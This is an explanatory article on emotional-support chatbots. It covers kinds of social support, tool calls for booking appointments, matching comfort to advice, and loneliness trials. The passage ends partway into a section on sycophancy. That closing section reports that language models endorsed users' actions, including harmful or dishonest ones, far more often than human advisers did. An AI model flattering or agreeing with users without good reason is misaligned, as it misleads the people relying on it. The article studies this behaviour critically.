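# Emotional-support chatbots: encouragement, reassurance and practical help through tools

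## Two ways a chatbot can answer a worried person

An emotional-support chatbot is a computer program that people talk to about stress, loneliness, illness or other troubles for comfort or help. Most now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Some companies sell chatbots specifically for this, but people also take their worries to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Early systems could only talk. Newer ones can also search the web, read a map or calendar and make a booking, so their designers have to decide when the chatbot should comfort a worried person and when it should use these tools to help.

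In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot at half past one in the morning but does not ask for anything. Three weeks ago, the machine at her pharmacy gave a high blood-pressure reading. She has meant to see a doctor ever since but keeps putting it off, and now she cannot sleep.

A chatbot that only encourages might write: "I'm sorry, that sounds like an exhausting three weeks. A lot of people put off this kind of visit, so please don't be hard on yourself. You're stronger than you think, and I'm sure everything will be fine. Try to get some rest."

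A chatbot with access to her practice's appointment calendar might write: "I'm sorry, that sounds like an exhausting three weeks. A lot of people put off this kind of visit, so please don't be hard on yourself. The nurse at your practice is free to check your blood pressure on Thursday at 8:40. Shall I book that? If you'd rather think about it, I can look again in the morning."

Both replies open with the same sentences. Then one chatbot makes a promise about her health, and the other gives her a time and an offer. Neither asks how high the reading was or how she feels now, which a nurse would surely want to know.

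### Four kinds of support

*Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis* (Cohen and Wills, 1985) reviewed research on why people with supportive relationships tend to be in better health, and described four resources that other people can provide.

| Kind of support | What it consists of | For the woman with the high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (Cohen and Wills say "esteem support") | Showing a person that others value and accept them, faults and difficulties included | "Please don't be hard on yourself" |
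| Informational | Help in defining, understanding and coping with a problem | Telling her that the nurse has a check free on Thursday |
| Practical (the research literature says "instrumental") | Money, material resources and needed services | Booking the check |
| Companionship | Spending time together in leisure, which can also distract from worry | Chatting about films until she feels sleepy |

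The distinction matters because Cohen and Wills expected the four kinds of support to help in different circumstances. On their account, people feel stress when they judge a situation to be threatening or demanding and have no suitable response. They then feel helpless, and may think less of themselves for failing to cope. Emotional support counters the loss of self-esteem. Informational support counters the helplessness, either by showing that the threat is smaller than it looked or by suggesting what to do. Nearly all stress involves these feelings, so both kinds of support should help with a wide range of troubles. Practical support and companionship should help more selectively, when they match the need that the event has created, such as money for a financial problem or company for someone who has lost it.

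An offer to book the visit would therefore help the woman in the example a lot if the chore of arranging it is what stops her from going. If she is afraid of what the doctor will find, the booking may not ease her fear.

These findings may not apply to software. Cohen and Wills covered studies up to 1983, and only of informal helpers such as family, friends and co-workers, not professionals. The evidence that support protects people under stress came from studies that measured whether people believed suitable help was available to them. This doesn't show that one well-judged message at night helps. The four kinds of support also often occur together in ordinary life, since a person with plenty of company usually has someone to ask for a lift as well.

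Psychologists use the term "instrumental support" in a fairly settled sense. *Friends, Social Support, and Stress*, for instance, classes guidance and advice as informational support and reserves "instrumental" for resources and services. Some AI researchers use the word more loosely. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots that have tools, applies it to concrete guidance as well as practical assistance. But all 31 of its tools fetch information or content: maps, weather, news, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and music. Nearly all of that is informational support by the older definitions.

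The line is hard to draw, even for researchers. In *ComPASS*, a test of chatbots with a wider set of tools, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Cohen and Wills's four kinds of support and asked five psychology researchers to assign each of twelve tools to one of them. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A tool that writes out a solution to the user's problem was classified as mainly instrumental, although the user still has to carry out the solution. So when a paper reports a gain from "instrumental support", it is worth checking whether the chatbot did any of the task or only described it.

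### How a tool call works

In a tool call, a language model sends a request to outside software, such as a map, calendar or booking service, and then uses the result. The process takes four steps.

1. The model decides whether it needs anything from outside. It works from the conversation and from a written description of each available tool, which covers what the tool does and what details it requires.
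2. The model sends a request, consisting of the tool's name and those details. For the woman's message this could be the appointment search, with the name of her practice, the type of visit and the next seven days. The model only writes the request; the program around it runs the search.
3. The model receives a result. The program adds this to the text that the model has to work with. It may be a list of free times, an error message, or nothing.
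4. The model writes the reply, drawing on the result.

Huang and colleagues set this out in two lines:

c = Agent(q, T, P)

r_a = Agent(q, P, r_t)

Here q is the user's message, T is the set of tool descriptions, and P is a profile of the user (age, background, preferences). The call c consists of a tool t and its details p. The software returns the result r_t, and the model uses that result, the message and the profile to write the reply r_a. Because the model writes the reply in a separate step, a chatbot can search correctly and still report the result badly, or report it accurately but in a tone too impersonal for a worried person.

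In the set-up of Sui and colleagues, the model can make several tool calls before it answers, repeating the first three steps each time. The user sees only the finished text, so the woman cannot tell from the reply whether "Thursday at 8:40" came from the calendar. A model with no access to a calendar could produce the same sentence. It would then be an unsupported claim, a factual statement that can be traced neither to what the user said nor to a tool's result. AI researchers usually call this a hallucination.

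Tools also differ in their lasting effects. Searching the practice's calendar doesn't change it, but booking an appointment takes the slot away from other patients, puts her name in the practice's records and may send a reminder to a phone that someone else in the house can read. She can ignore or correct a wrong time in the search results, but a wrong booking takes work to undo. This is why the chatbot in the second reply searches first and asks before it books. Searching has a smaller drawback, which is that it passes her health worry on to another piece of software.

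Huang and colleagues give their chatbots two tools that take actions, a schedule manager and a medical assistant that keeps appointment records. They built their tools as lightweight or simulated versions for testing, so no patient received an actual appointment. Sui and colleagues include no tools that take actions.

### From empathetic replies to tools

Huang and colleagues trace research on emotional-support chatbots to EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in 2019. In its task, one party mentions something happy or sad in everyday chat, and the model has to respond with fitting empathy. In 2021 Siyang Liu and colleagues narrowed the task to people in distress with a second collection, ESConv. The model now had to understand the person's situation over several turns and choose among strategies for helping. For some years after that,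 researchers mostly worked on improving the text of the chatbots' replies.

The 2026 papers add tools for somewhat different reasons. Sui and colleagues are concerned with facts, and argue that a model confined to text will either give generic advice or fill in details about the person's surroundings that it cannot know, and that it loses the person's trust when it does. Huang and colleagues are more concerned with range, since friends do more for each other than say sympathetic things. Both groups set out to show what tools can add, and they treat comfort without tools mainly as something to improve on. Their framing therefore doesn't show how much comfort achieves by itself, but psychologists have their own evidence on that question.

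### How many people ask, and what they get

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. In the same survey, 20% said they use them for medical advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The woman in the example, whose medical worry keeps her awake, could belong to either of the first two groups.

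Other surveys produce larger numbers, mostly because they ask a broader question or count a different population. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but those purposes include amusement and role-play. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those with severe psychological distress, had sought emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health from it. The one in ten that Gottfried and colleagues found is a share of all US adults, only about half of whom use chatbots, so it comes to roughly a fifth of users, which is closer to Gawel's figure. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of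 more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% of whom had asked AI for advice of some kind.

The public is divided on whether it does them good. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 US adults, 29% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for support with stress, 22% thought they do more to help, and 31% were not sure. For loneliness, 39% thought they do more to hurt and 19% thought they do more to help. People who use AI in this way are happier with it, and 59% of them agreed in the Elon University survey that it gives them the support they need. Both surveys measured opinions about chatbots rather than their effects. People who have never tried one are guessing, and a person who feels well supported by one may still not have seen a doctor a month later.

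Reassurance is empty when it comforts a person without giving them either a reason to worry less or a way to deal with the worry. "I'm sure everything will be fine" is a clear example. The chatbot has no information about the woman's blood pressure beyond what she has just typed, so its confidence gives her no reason to worry less, and the sentence gives her nothing to do. The remark that many people put off such visits is more helpful if part of what keeps her awake is shame at the delay, because it gives her some reason to feel less ashamed.

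A chatbot can use a tool and still give an empty reply. It might search for music and send her a playlist for sleeping, which is pleasant but leaves the reading unchecked. It might find no appointment before next month and cheerfully tell her that help is on its way. Or she may already have an appointment on Friday and be lying awake because of it, so offering her the Thursday slot would not address her worry.

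Words alone can be enough, however. Without using a tool, the chatbot could give her a way to begin by suggesting, "When the practice opens, you could ring and say, 'I had a high reading at the pharmacy and I'd like someone to check it.'" A good explanation of what a high reading can mean and what usually happens next may also calm her, as doctors' explanations do. Researchers call this cognitive reassurance, while affective reassurance works through warmth and general optimism. If she already has an appointment on Friday and only wants someone to know that she is frightened, a kind answer with no plan in it may be the right one. She could have sent the same message in any of these situations.

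## Finding out whether the person wants comfort, information or help

### Matching support to the problem

Some psychologists have tried to use the kind of trouble a person is in to work out what support they need. Carolyn Cutrona (1990; also Cutrona and Russell, 1990) proposed an "optimal matching" model, which pairs each kind of stressful event with the kind of support that best protects health afterwards. The match depends mainly on whether the person can change the event. If they can, they need information and practical help, which make it easier to act. If they can't, they have to live with their feelings about it, and emotional support helps more. On this view, a man who has lost his job needs leads and help with applications, while a man whose father has died needs someone to listen.

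*Social Support*, from the US National Cancer Institute, makes a stronger claim: in theory, support should improve how people judge and cope with a situation only to the extent that its type fits what the situation demands. This leads to the testable predictions that information should help people more when they can act on it, and comfort should help more when they can't. Support of the wrong type should help little, even when it is given kindly.

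Tests with married couples supported only part of this theory. In one, sixty people told their spouse about a stressful event, and observers rated how much control the person had over it. Spouses gave information most often when the stressed partner had a lot of control, as the theory suggests. But of the five types of support measured, information was the only one that people rated differently depending on control. Another test, with 59 couples, defined a match by the conversation instead of the event. Emotional support counted as matching if the person had just disclosed feelings, and information counted if they had just asked for it. The researchers found partial evidence for their prediction that people who received matching support would see their partner as more sensitive.

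*Meta-analytic and multiwave comparison of emotional support and instrumental support* combined 142 samples with 68,354 participants. It found that workers who received one of these kinds of support at work tended to receive the other, and that both kinds were similarly related to how they fared at work. When people tend to receive both, it is hard to show that either suits a particular problem better. Matching support to the problem may also matter less than the theory implies.

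Most troubles also have a part the person can change and a part they can't. The woman with the high reading can decide whether a nurse checks her blood pressure, but not what the nurse will find. What she can change also depends on who is helping. In the test with sixty married people, the spouse's control over the event, as well as the participant's own, affected how participants rated the support. Similarly, a chatbot that can book appointments can remove an obstacle that a chatbot without tools can only discuss.

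Troubles differ in more than how controllable they are. Dunkel Schetter and Folkman (1987) list other differences, including how intense, long-lasting or ambiguous the trouble is, and what the person has at stake. They add that the way someone copes gives other people cues about the support they want. Two patients with the same blood-pressure reading may cope differently, one by looking up monitors and the other by trying not to think about it. A chatbot can therefore use the event to make a first guess about what support the person wants, but the person's own words are better evidence.

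### How people take practical help

Comfort and practical help are also harder to separate than the theory suggests. Semmer and colleagues (2008) asked 67 hospital patients to describe occasions when someone had supported them and explain why it had helped. They coded each of the 109 occasions for both what the supporter did and what it meant to the patient, counting information and practical help together as "instrumental" support. In many cases, patients valued instrumental support because it showed care, understanding or esteem. They hardly ever valued emotional support for instrumental reasons. For instance, a patient whose sister brought clean clothes might care less about the clothes than about her sister having thought to bring them.

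Sui and colleagues cite this work when they divide support into affective and instrumental kinds, but the patients' accounts suggest that one act often provides both.

The pattern held only for family and friends. When medical staff did something practical, patients mostly valued the practical result. It isn't obvious which group a chatbot belongs to. A companion app that someone talks to every night may be closer to a friend, while a booking assistant on a doctor's website is probably closer to a receptionist. If the woman is using the booking assistant, an appointment on Thursday at 8:40 may be useful without making her feel cared for, so the sympathetic sentences before the offer have to do that.

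Help can also make people feel worse. *Invisible support and adjustment to stress* (Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler, 2000) used daily diaries from couples dealing with a major source of stress. Supporters often recorded giving help that their partners did not record receiving, and this "invisible" support was associated with better adjustment. Bolger and colleagues suggest that noticing help can be distressing. One reason may be that receiving support lowers a person's self-esteem or draws more attention to the problem (Maisel and Gable, 2009). Someone who sees others stepping in may conclude that they look unable to cope.

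Whether support makes someone feel worse may depend on the kind of support. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (2006) analyses diaries kept by 68 law graduates and their partners in the month before the New York bar examination. When partners reported giving practical support, the graduates were less tired and had more energy. When the graduates noticed that they were receiving emotional support, their anger, anxiety and low mood increased. Comfort may therefore not always be the safe choice, but the diaries don't prove that it did the harm, because partners probably offer more of it, and more openly, when someone is already having a bad week.

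Other studies suggest that invisibility may not be what matters. Maisel and Gable followed 67 couples who lived together and found that visible and invisible support were both associated with less sadness and anxiety, but only when the support was responsive, meaning that it showed understanding and care. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, invisible support had no overall link with depression, and women whose partners gave more of it had more depressive symptoms. The measure is also weak. According to *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management*, a plan for a study of couples living with diabetes, researchers usually calculate invisible support by counting the help that one partner reports giving and the other does not mention. A husband who exaggerates what he did would therefore appear to have given invisible support.

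A chatbot can hardly support anyone invisibly, since its help arrives as text, and making a booking without telling the person would be a serious fault. But it can avoid making people feel incapable. For example, it could say "The nurse is free on Thursday at 8:40, if that's easier than ringing" instead of "Since you keep putting this off, I'll take care of it for you." Both offer much the same help, but the second reminds the woman that she has failed to arrange a visit for three weeks.

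### Comfort, questions, then advice

Many people want comfort and help in the same conversation, so the order matters too. Siyang Liu and colleagues built the ESConv collection around three stages adapted from a model of counselling. The supporter explores the problem, mostly by asking about it, then comforts the person by showing understanding, and finally helps them act. Supporters can move between the stages as needed.

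In the model in *When Should Advice Be Given* (Feng, 2014), a helper first gives emotional support, then asks about the problem and analyses it with the person, and only then gives advice. Comfort eases the fear or anger that comes with a problem and makes the rest of the conversation friendlier. The questions show whether advice is needed at all. Even someone who asks for advice may have already tried the obvious solution, or may have a reason why it won't work. Questions also let people show what they know and can do, which makes the advice less of a slight, since advice can imply that they lack knowledge or competence.

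To test the model, Feng wrote eleven versions of a conversation in which a friend gives advice about a failed exam, and eleven about a badly paid part-time job. For each problem, six versions contained comfort, questions and advice, each in a different order, four contained advice and either comfort or questions, and one contained only advice. Each of 572 American and 540 Chinese students read one conversation, imagined that the friend was talking to them, and rated the advice. Students in both countries thought the advice was better, and were more willing to follow it, when it came after comfort and then questions than in the other versions.

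This is good evidence for leaving advice until last. It is weaker evidence for putting comfort before questions, because only one of the ten other versions differed from Feng's model in that respect alone. In a chat, the disagreement with ESConv is also smaller than it looks, since one message can contain both a sympathetic sentence and a question. But until the chatbot has asked something, it can only offer comfort based on what the person has already said. "That sounds like an exhausting three weeks" draws on what the woman wrote, but "it's probably just the machine" would be a guess.

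Adding comfort or questions to advice improved American students' opinion of it more than Chinese students', and the effect was also stronger for students who thought of themselves as more independent of other people. Feng had expected this, partly because advice is a more accepted response to someone's troubles in China than in the United States. A chatbot with users in many countries may therefore need to give some of them advice sooner, though it would be a mistake to assume this from nationality alone.

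The students were also rating an imaginary friend's advice about an imaginary problem. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, 228 people discussed their own current problems with a friend, and researchers rated the quality of the comfort in the transcripts. That quality influenced how people judged the advice, by affecting how polite they found it and what they thought of its content. So comfort seems to matter in real conversations too, although these were with friends rather than chatbots.

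The advice also has to be good. An earlier dissertation on the same model, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, reports an experiment on what makes advice effective, with 227 Chinese and 248 American students. Advice was more effective when the friend was polite, explained why the suggested action would work and how the person could manage it, and admitted its possible limitations. A chatbot could tell the woman that a nurse's check would show whether the pharmacy machine was right, that the first free time is before work, and that one check may not be conclusive.

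### What chatbot users want

Nearly all of this research is about people helping people. But in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China in the summer of 2025 about the support they felt they got from chatbots. The researchers measured the four kinds of support with a 26-item questionnaire and sorted people with similar answers into five groups. Each group's scores show how far it was above or below the sample average, in standard deviations.

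| Group | People | Emotional | Companionship | Informational | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo-Companion | 378 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Moderate-Low | 235 | 0.02 | -0.31 | -0.65 | -0.75 |
| Resource-Oriented | 174 | -0.51 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Minimal Support | 154 | -1.36 | -1.37 | -1.66 | -1.50 |
| Utilitarian | 149 | -0.62 | -0.95 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The largest group got the most comfort from chatbots, and also more information and practical support than average. So a designer who sorts users into those who want comfort and those who want help would misjudge many of them. Some people come closer to wanting only one thing, such as the Utilitarian group, who found chatbots useful but not especially comforting.

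Members of the Emo-Companion group also reported the lowest wellbeing and the least support from other people. The survey can't show why, but people with little support may turn to chatbots for comfort, an explanation Wang-Sun and colleagues find in earlier research. The groups are rough, since a different method or sample could produce a different number of them. Participants reported what they felt they received over time, which is not quite the same as what they wanted and doesn't show what any of them would want on a particular night.

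For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One of them, a man of 20, used his companion to calm down between therapy sessions. He had been frustrated by a previous therapist who often gave him advice and then kept asking whether he had tried it. "I didn't want advice," he said. He wanted someone to listen and tell him that they understood, and some of his AI companions did that.

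He was the only one to make this comparison, and others in the same small group welcomed advice. One woman regularly asked her companion about her relationships with other people. Another credited hers with nudging her to take her medication. She also liked not having to spell out what she needed, which is a reason to ask few questions. Chen and Hiniker ask whether users need what they want. One man's companion helped him manage his stress, and he then stopped his medication and therapy. He was pleased with the result, but people normally make such decisions with a therapist. Asking what someone wants can help a chatbot begin the conversation, but it may still have to raise something the person would rather avoid.

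### Asking, and noticing a wrong guess

These findings suggest a procedure for a chatbot, although none of the studies tested it as a whole. The chatbot first looks for cues in the message. "Can you find me a time?" is a request for practical help, "Is 165 high?" for information, and "I just need to tell someone" for listening. Asking what the person wants would then only slow things down. Other cues are weaker. People who list everything they have already tried probably don't want those things suggested again. People who keep blaming themselves may need to hear that the delay was understandable before they can think about the next step. Sui and colleagues build a similar difference into their simulated users, some of whom calm down by taking action while others need their feelings acknowledged first.

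The chatbot should also consider what it can do. If it can't access a medical practice's calendar, it shouldn't hint that it can arrange a visit. If the message mentions chest pain or another sign of an emergency, it should tell the person to get urgent help before asking what kind of support they want.

The woman has put off a visit for three weeks, which suggests a practical obstacle, and she can't sleep, which suggests fear. She hasn't asked for anything, so one short question is worth the extra turn: "I'm sorry, that's a long time to have this on your mind. Do you want to talk it through, or shall we sort out the appointment?" It opens with some comfort, as Feng recommends, and offers two things the chatbot can do. She can answer in a word or two, which matters when she is tired and upset. "How can I best support you right now?" would leave her to work out what is possible.

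The question's weakness is that it assumes she has no appointment yet. If the conversation doesn't make that clear, "Have you managed to get a check booked?" may be better, because the answer will change what the chatbot should do next. Asking both questions at once would start to feel like filling in a form.

She may well answer "both". Then the chatbot can let her talk first and come back to the appointment once she has said what worries her. Or she may write "I don't know, I'm just so tired". Repeating the question would put pressure on her, so it is better to respond to the tiredness and leave a small offer open: "Then let's not decide anything now. I can look for a time whenever you like, tonight or tomorrow." She can then accept help in her next message, but she hasn't been given a task at half past one in the morning if she only wanted to be heard. The offer is needed because, with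 comfort alone, she might close the app and put off the visit for another three weeks.

The chatbot will sometimes guess wrong, and her next message often shows how.

| What the chatbot did | What she writes next | What probably went wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the Thursday check | "I know, I should have gone weeks ago" | She took the offer as criticism | Say that the delay is understandable, and don't repeat the offer yet |
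| Offered the Thursday check | "Yes, but what if it's something serious?" | Fear is stopping her, not the chore of booking | Ask what she is most afraid of |
| Offered the Thursday check | "I've already got one on Friday" | The chatbot assumed that she had no appointment | Drop the search and ask how she feels about Friday |
| Comforted her | "Thanks, but what do I actually do?" | She wanted information or practical help | Suggest the check and offer to find a time |
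| Comforted her | The same worry again, in stronger words | The comfort was too general to reach the worry | Ask which part of it keeps her awake |

In each case the chatbot should change what it is offering. The therapist the young man complained about instead kept returning to advice he hadn't wanted. A brief acknowledgement before the change ("Sorry, I jumped ahead there") is enough, since a long apology would make her look after the chatbot.

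Short replies are the hardest to interpret. "OK, thanks, goodnight" could come from someone who feels better or from someone who has given up on the conversation. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed said goodnight to her companion chatbot because she was angry with it, and was more upset when it simply said goodnight back. A chatbot can't reliably tell these cases apart, but it can write a reply that suits either: "Goodnight. If this is still bothering you tomorrow, we can talk about it or look for a time, whichever you prefer."

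## Comforting with words, and what comfort achieves by itself

### The case for comfort alone

Suppose the woman with the high reading answers that she would rather talk it through. The chatbot then has only words to offer, but there is a good case that they may be enough.

Many troubles can't be fixed, and for these the optimal matching model recommends emotional support. Someone waiting for a biopsy result, for example, may take a list of next steps as a sign that nobody has understood. Other troubles can be fixed, but not at the hour when they hurt most. The woman's practice is closed at half past one in the morning. If talking leaves her calm enough to sleep, that is worth something even if it brings the visit no closer.

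Feeling heard may also be good in itself. People who tell a friend about a bad day usually want someone to know about it, whether or not the friend can help. Words also carry fewer practical risks than tool calls.

For some people, a chatbot may be the only listener available at night. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have fared without the app. But if even a few of them are right, conversation alone helped them a great deal.

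All this assumes that the comfort is any good, and some of what people say to comfort each other makes things worse.

### Denying, acknowledging and exploring a feeling

The communication researcher Brant Burleson ranked comforting messages by how "person-centred" they are, meaning how far they recognise the other person's feelings and treat them as legitimate. His scale has nine steps, which researchers usually group into three levels.

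| Level | What the message does | To the woman with the high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Denies the feeling, by criticising it or telling the person how to feel instead | "It's only a pharmacy machine. You shouldn't be losing sleep over it." |
| Middle | Acknowledges the feeling without going into it, through sympathy, distraction or an explanation of the event | "I'm sorry, that sounds like an exhausting three weeks." |
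| High | Names the feeling, treats it as understandable and helps the person explore it | "It sounds as if you're frightened of what they'll find, and maybe a bit ashamed of having waited. What goes through your mind when you think about ringing?" |

People generally find high-level messages the most comforting, though low-level ones aren't always unkind. "I'm sure everything will be fine" sounds warm, but it implies that the woman's fear has no basis, which gives her little chance to talk about it.

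*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its study of chatbots. Its codebook defines sympathy as expressing sorrow at someone's situation, often from the outside and without fully understanding the experience. Empathy requires naming the person's emotions, showing an understanding of them, or gently asking about unspoken feelings. During the codebook's development, agreement was fairly good on which messages contained sympathy (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78) and empathy (0.66), but poor on encouragement (0.39). Anyone judging a chatbot's replies will therefore probably get more consistent results by checking whether it named or asked about a feeling than by checking whether it was encouraging.

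A chatbot that names a feeling may name the wrong one. The woman might be angry with the pharmacy for frightening her, not ashamed. "It sounds as if" and the question at the end make it easy for her to correct the guess.

Chatbots already do well at sounding comforting. *HEART* (2026) compared how people and 16 language models wrote the supporter's next message in 300 emotional-support conversations based on ESConv. Human raters chose between pairs of replies without knowing who wrote them. When one reply came from a model and the other from a person, raters preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

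The human supporters used a wider range of approaches, though. They mixed validation with reframing and reminders of what the person could do, while the models mostly reassured, acknowledged and encouraged, which puts much of their writing at about Burleson's middle level. In 20 of the conversations, the distressed person was angry, sceptical or refused help. The human supporters were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary in these conversations. The models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere, and they lost their lead over the human supporters.

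The raters were also reading other people's conversations, so they could judge how empathic a reply sounded but not whether it would have been comforting at the time. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the ranking. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer the newest, so the gap in range may have narrowed.

### Relief and recovery

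A person can feel better after talking without being any less troubled by what they talked about. In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé (2012) examined this by showing people an upsetting film and then having them talk about it with a listener. Some listeners validated the person's feelings with understanding and sympathy, while others helped the person see the events differently.

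The validating listeners made people feel closer to them and less alone, but did not make the film less upsetting. It became less upsetting when the listener had helped the person see it differently. Relief means feeling better during the conversation and for a while afterwards, while recovery means that the event itself has become less distressing to think about.

If the chatbot only validates, the woman may sleep tonight and feel the same dread when she next walks past the pharmacy. To help her recover, it could suggest another way to see the past three weeks: "You've thought about that reading every day since. That doesn't sound like someone who doesn't care about her health." This addresses her shame and relies only on what she has said. Her fear of the reading is harder to reframe without medical facts.

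Reframing has to wait until she has had a chance to describe the feeling. If the chatbot had opened with that remark, she might reasonably have heard it as "you have nothing to feel bad about", which is close to Burleson's low level. People go back to listeners who only validate because each conversation feels good and then the distress returns. When the worry is about health, this can develop into reassurance-seeking, where a person repeatedly asks to hear that all is well.

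Watching a film in a laboratory is much less upsetting than a bereavement or a medical scare, and the listeners were humans rather than chatbots. But studies of chatbots and loneliness have found a similar gap between how people feel after a chat and how they feel weeks later.

### Loneliness after one chat and after two weeks

The most encouraging early result came from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. They began with reviews of companion apps, in which users often mentioned feeling less lonely. The researchers couldn't tell from reviews whether the apps were responsible, so they then ran experiments. Talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing.

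The main reason seems to have been that people felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot conversed. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's comfort helps by itself. But the benefit did not build up when people used the companion every day for a week. De Freitas notes in a review of this work that each session brought relief but no lasting change.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania looked for a lasting change. Their paper in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* asks in its title whether a random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time. According to the university's own account, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they recruited 296 students in their first semester and randomly gave each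 of them one of three daily activities for two weeks:

- texting another first-year student, whom they did not know
- chatting with "Sam", a chatbot that the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend
- writing one sentence in a journal

The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before they started and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student had become less lonely. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the one-sentence journal did, although students reported less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

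Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did, so a lack of empathy does not explain the chatbot's lack of success. People in both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day, but students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that the chatbot may not have been able to give students the chance to care for someone else. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of those in the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

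Because the researchers assigned the activities at random, the trial can show causal effects, at least for these students over two weeks. It is less clear what about the human partner made the difference. Petrova points out that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, while Sam's users had no such meeting. De Freitas adds that it is uncertain whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and forgetting them would have made it a poor friend. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, so they had little room to improve. The trial also gives no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and Dunn thinks that companions might still help people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

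The two sets of experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they mostly measured different periods. De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured loneliness around the time of a chat, and Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them right afterwards. Her trial measured the longer run. In another trial that De Freitas describes, 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. A six-week trial of a wellness-oriented companion found better wellbeing among college students, but it compared them with students who received no app, so some of the gain could have come from having something new to do each day.

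Surveys of people who already use AI companions are harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Of these adults, 237 also donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions. About 12% of the participants said companionship was their main reason for using the service. They reported lower wellbeing than other users who were equally engaged with it (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively and among those more willing to disclose personal matters to them.

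The finding about disclosure is surprising, because people who open up to each other usually feel closer and better for it. The reason may be that a chatbot can't confide in return. But unhappy people may also have more to disclose. Conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress, and 18% of them touched on suicidal thoughts. The two patterns also did not appear when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from how people described their chatbot, rather than from their stated main purpose for using it. And across the whole sample, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing.

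The survey covered people's chatbot use and wellbeing at only one point in time, so these results can't show what caused what. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), the university's article about the study, nonetheless describes people as feeling lonelier after turning to chatbots for support. The safer conclusion is that chatbot companionship did not seem to make up for a small social network.

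Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for a year, which at least shows the order of events. They found initial evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that companionship from chatbots is followed by more loneliness. PsyPost reports that they urged caution because the analyses were exploratory, and in one of them greater chatbot use did not predict lower social connection later.

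The better-supported part of this research is also the more relevant one for the woman with the high reading. She wants to get through a bad night rather than make a chatbot her only friend, and a conversation in which she feels heard may well help.

### Validating a feeling without endorsing a judgement

Comfort can also do harm when it turns into agreement. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) follows the psychologist Marsha Linehan in defining emotional validation as recognising, understanding and acknowledging someone's feelings, thoughts and actions. A chatbot can acknowledge a thought without confirming it. "It makes sense that you've been dreading that call" validates the woman's feeling. "You were right to stay away" endorses her decision, and "doctors do only look for problems" endorses her view of other people.

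Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with users or flatters them without good reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, although the forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

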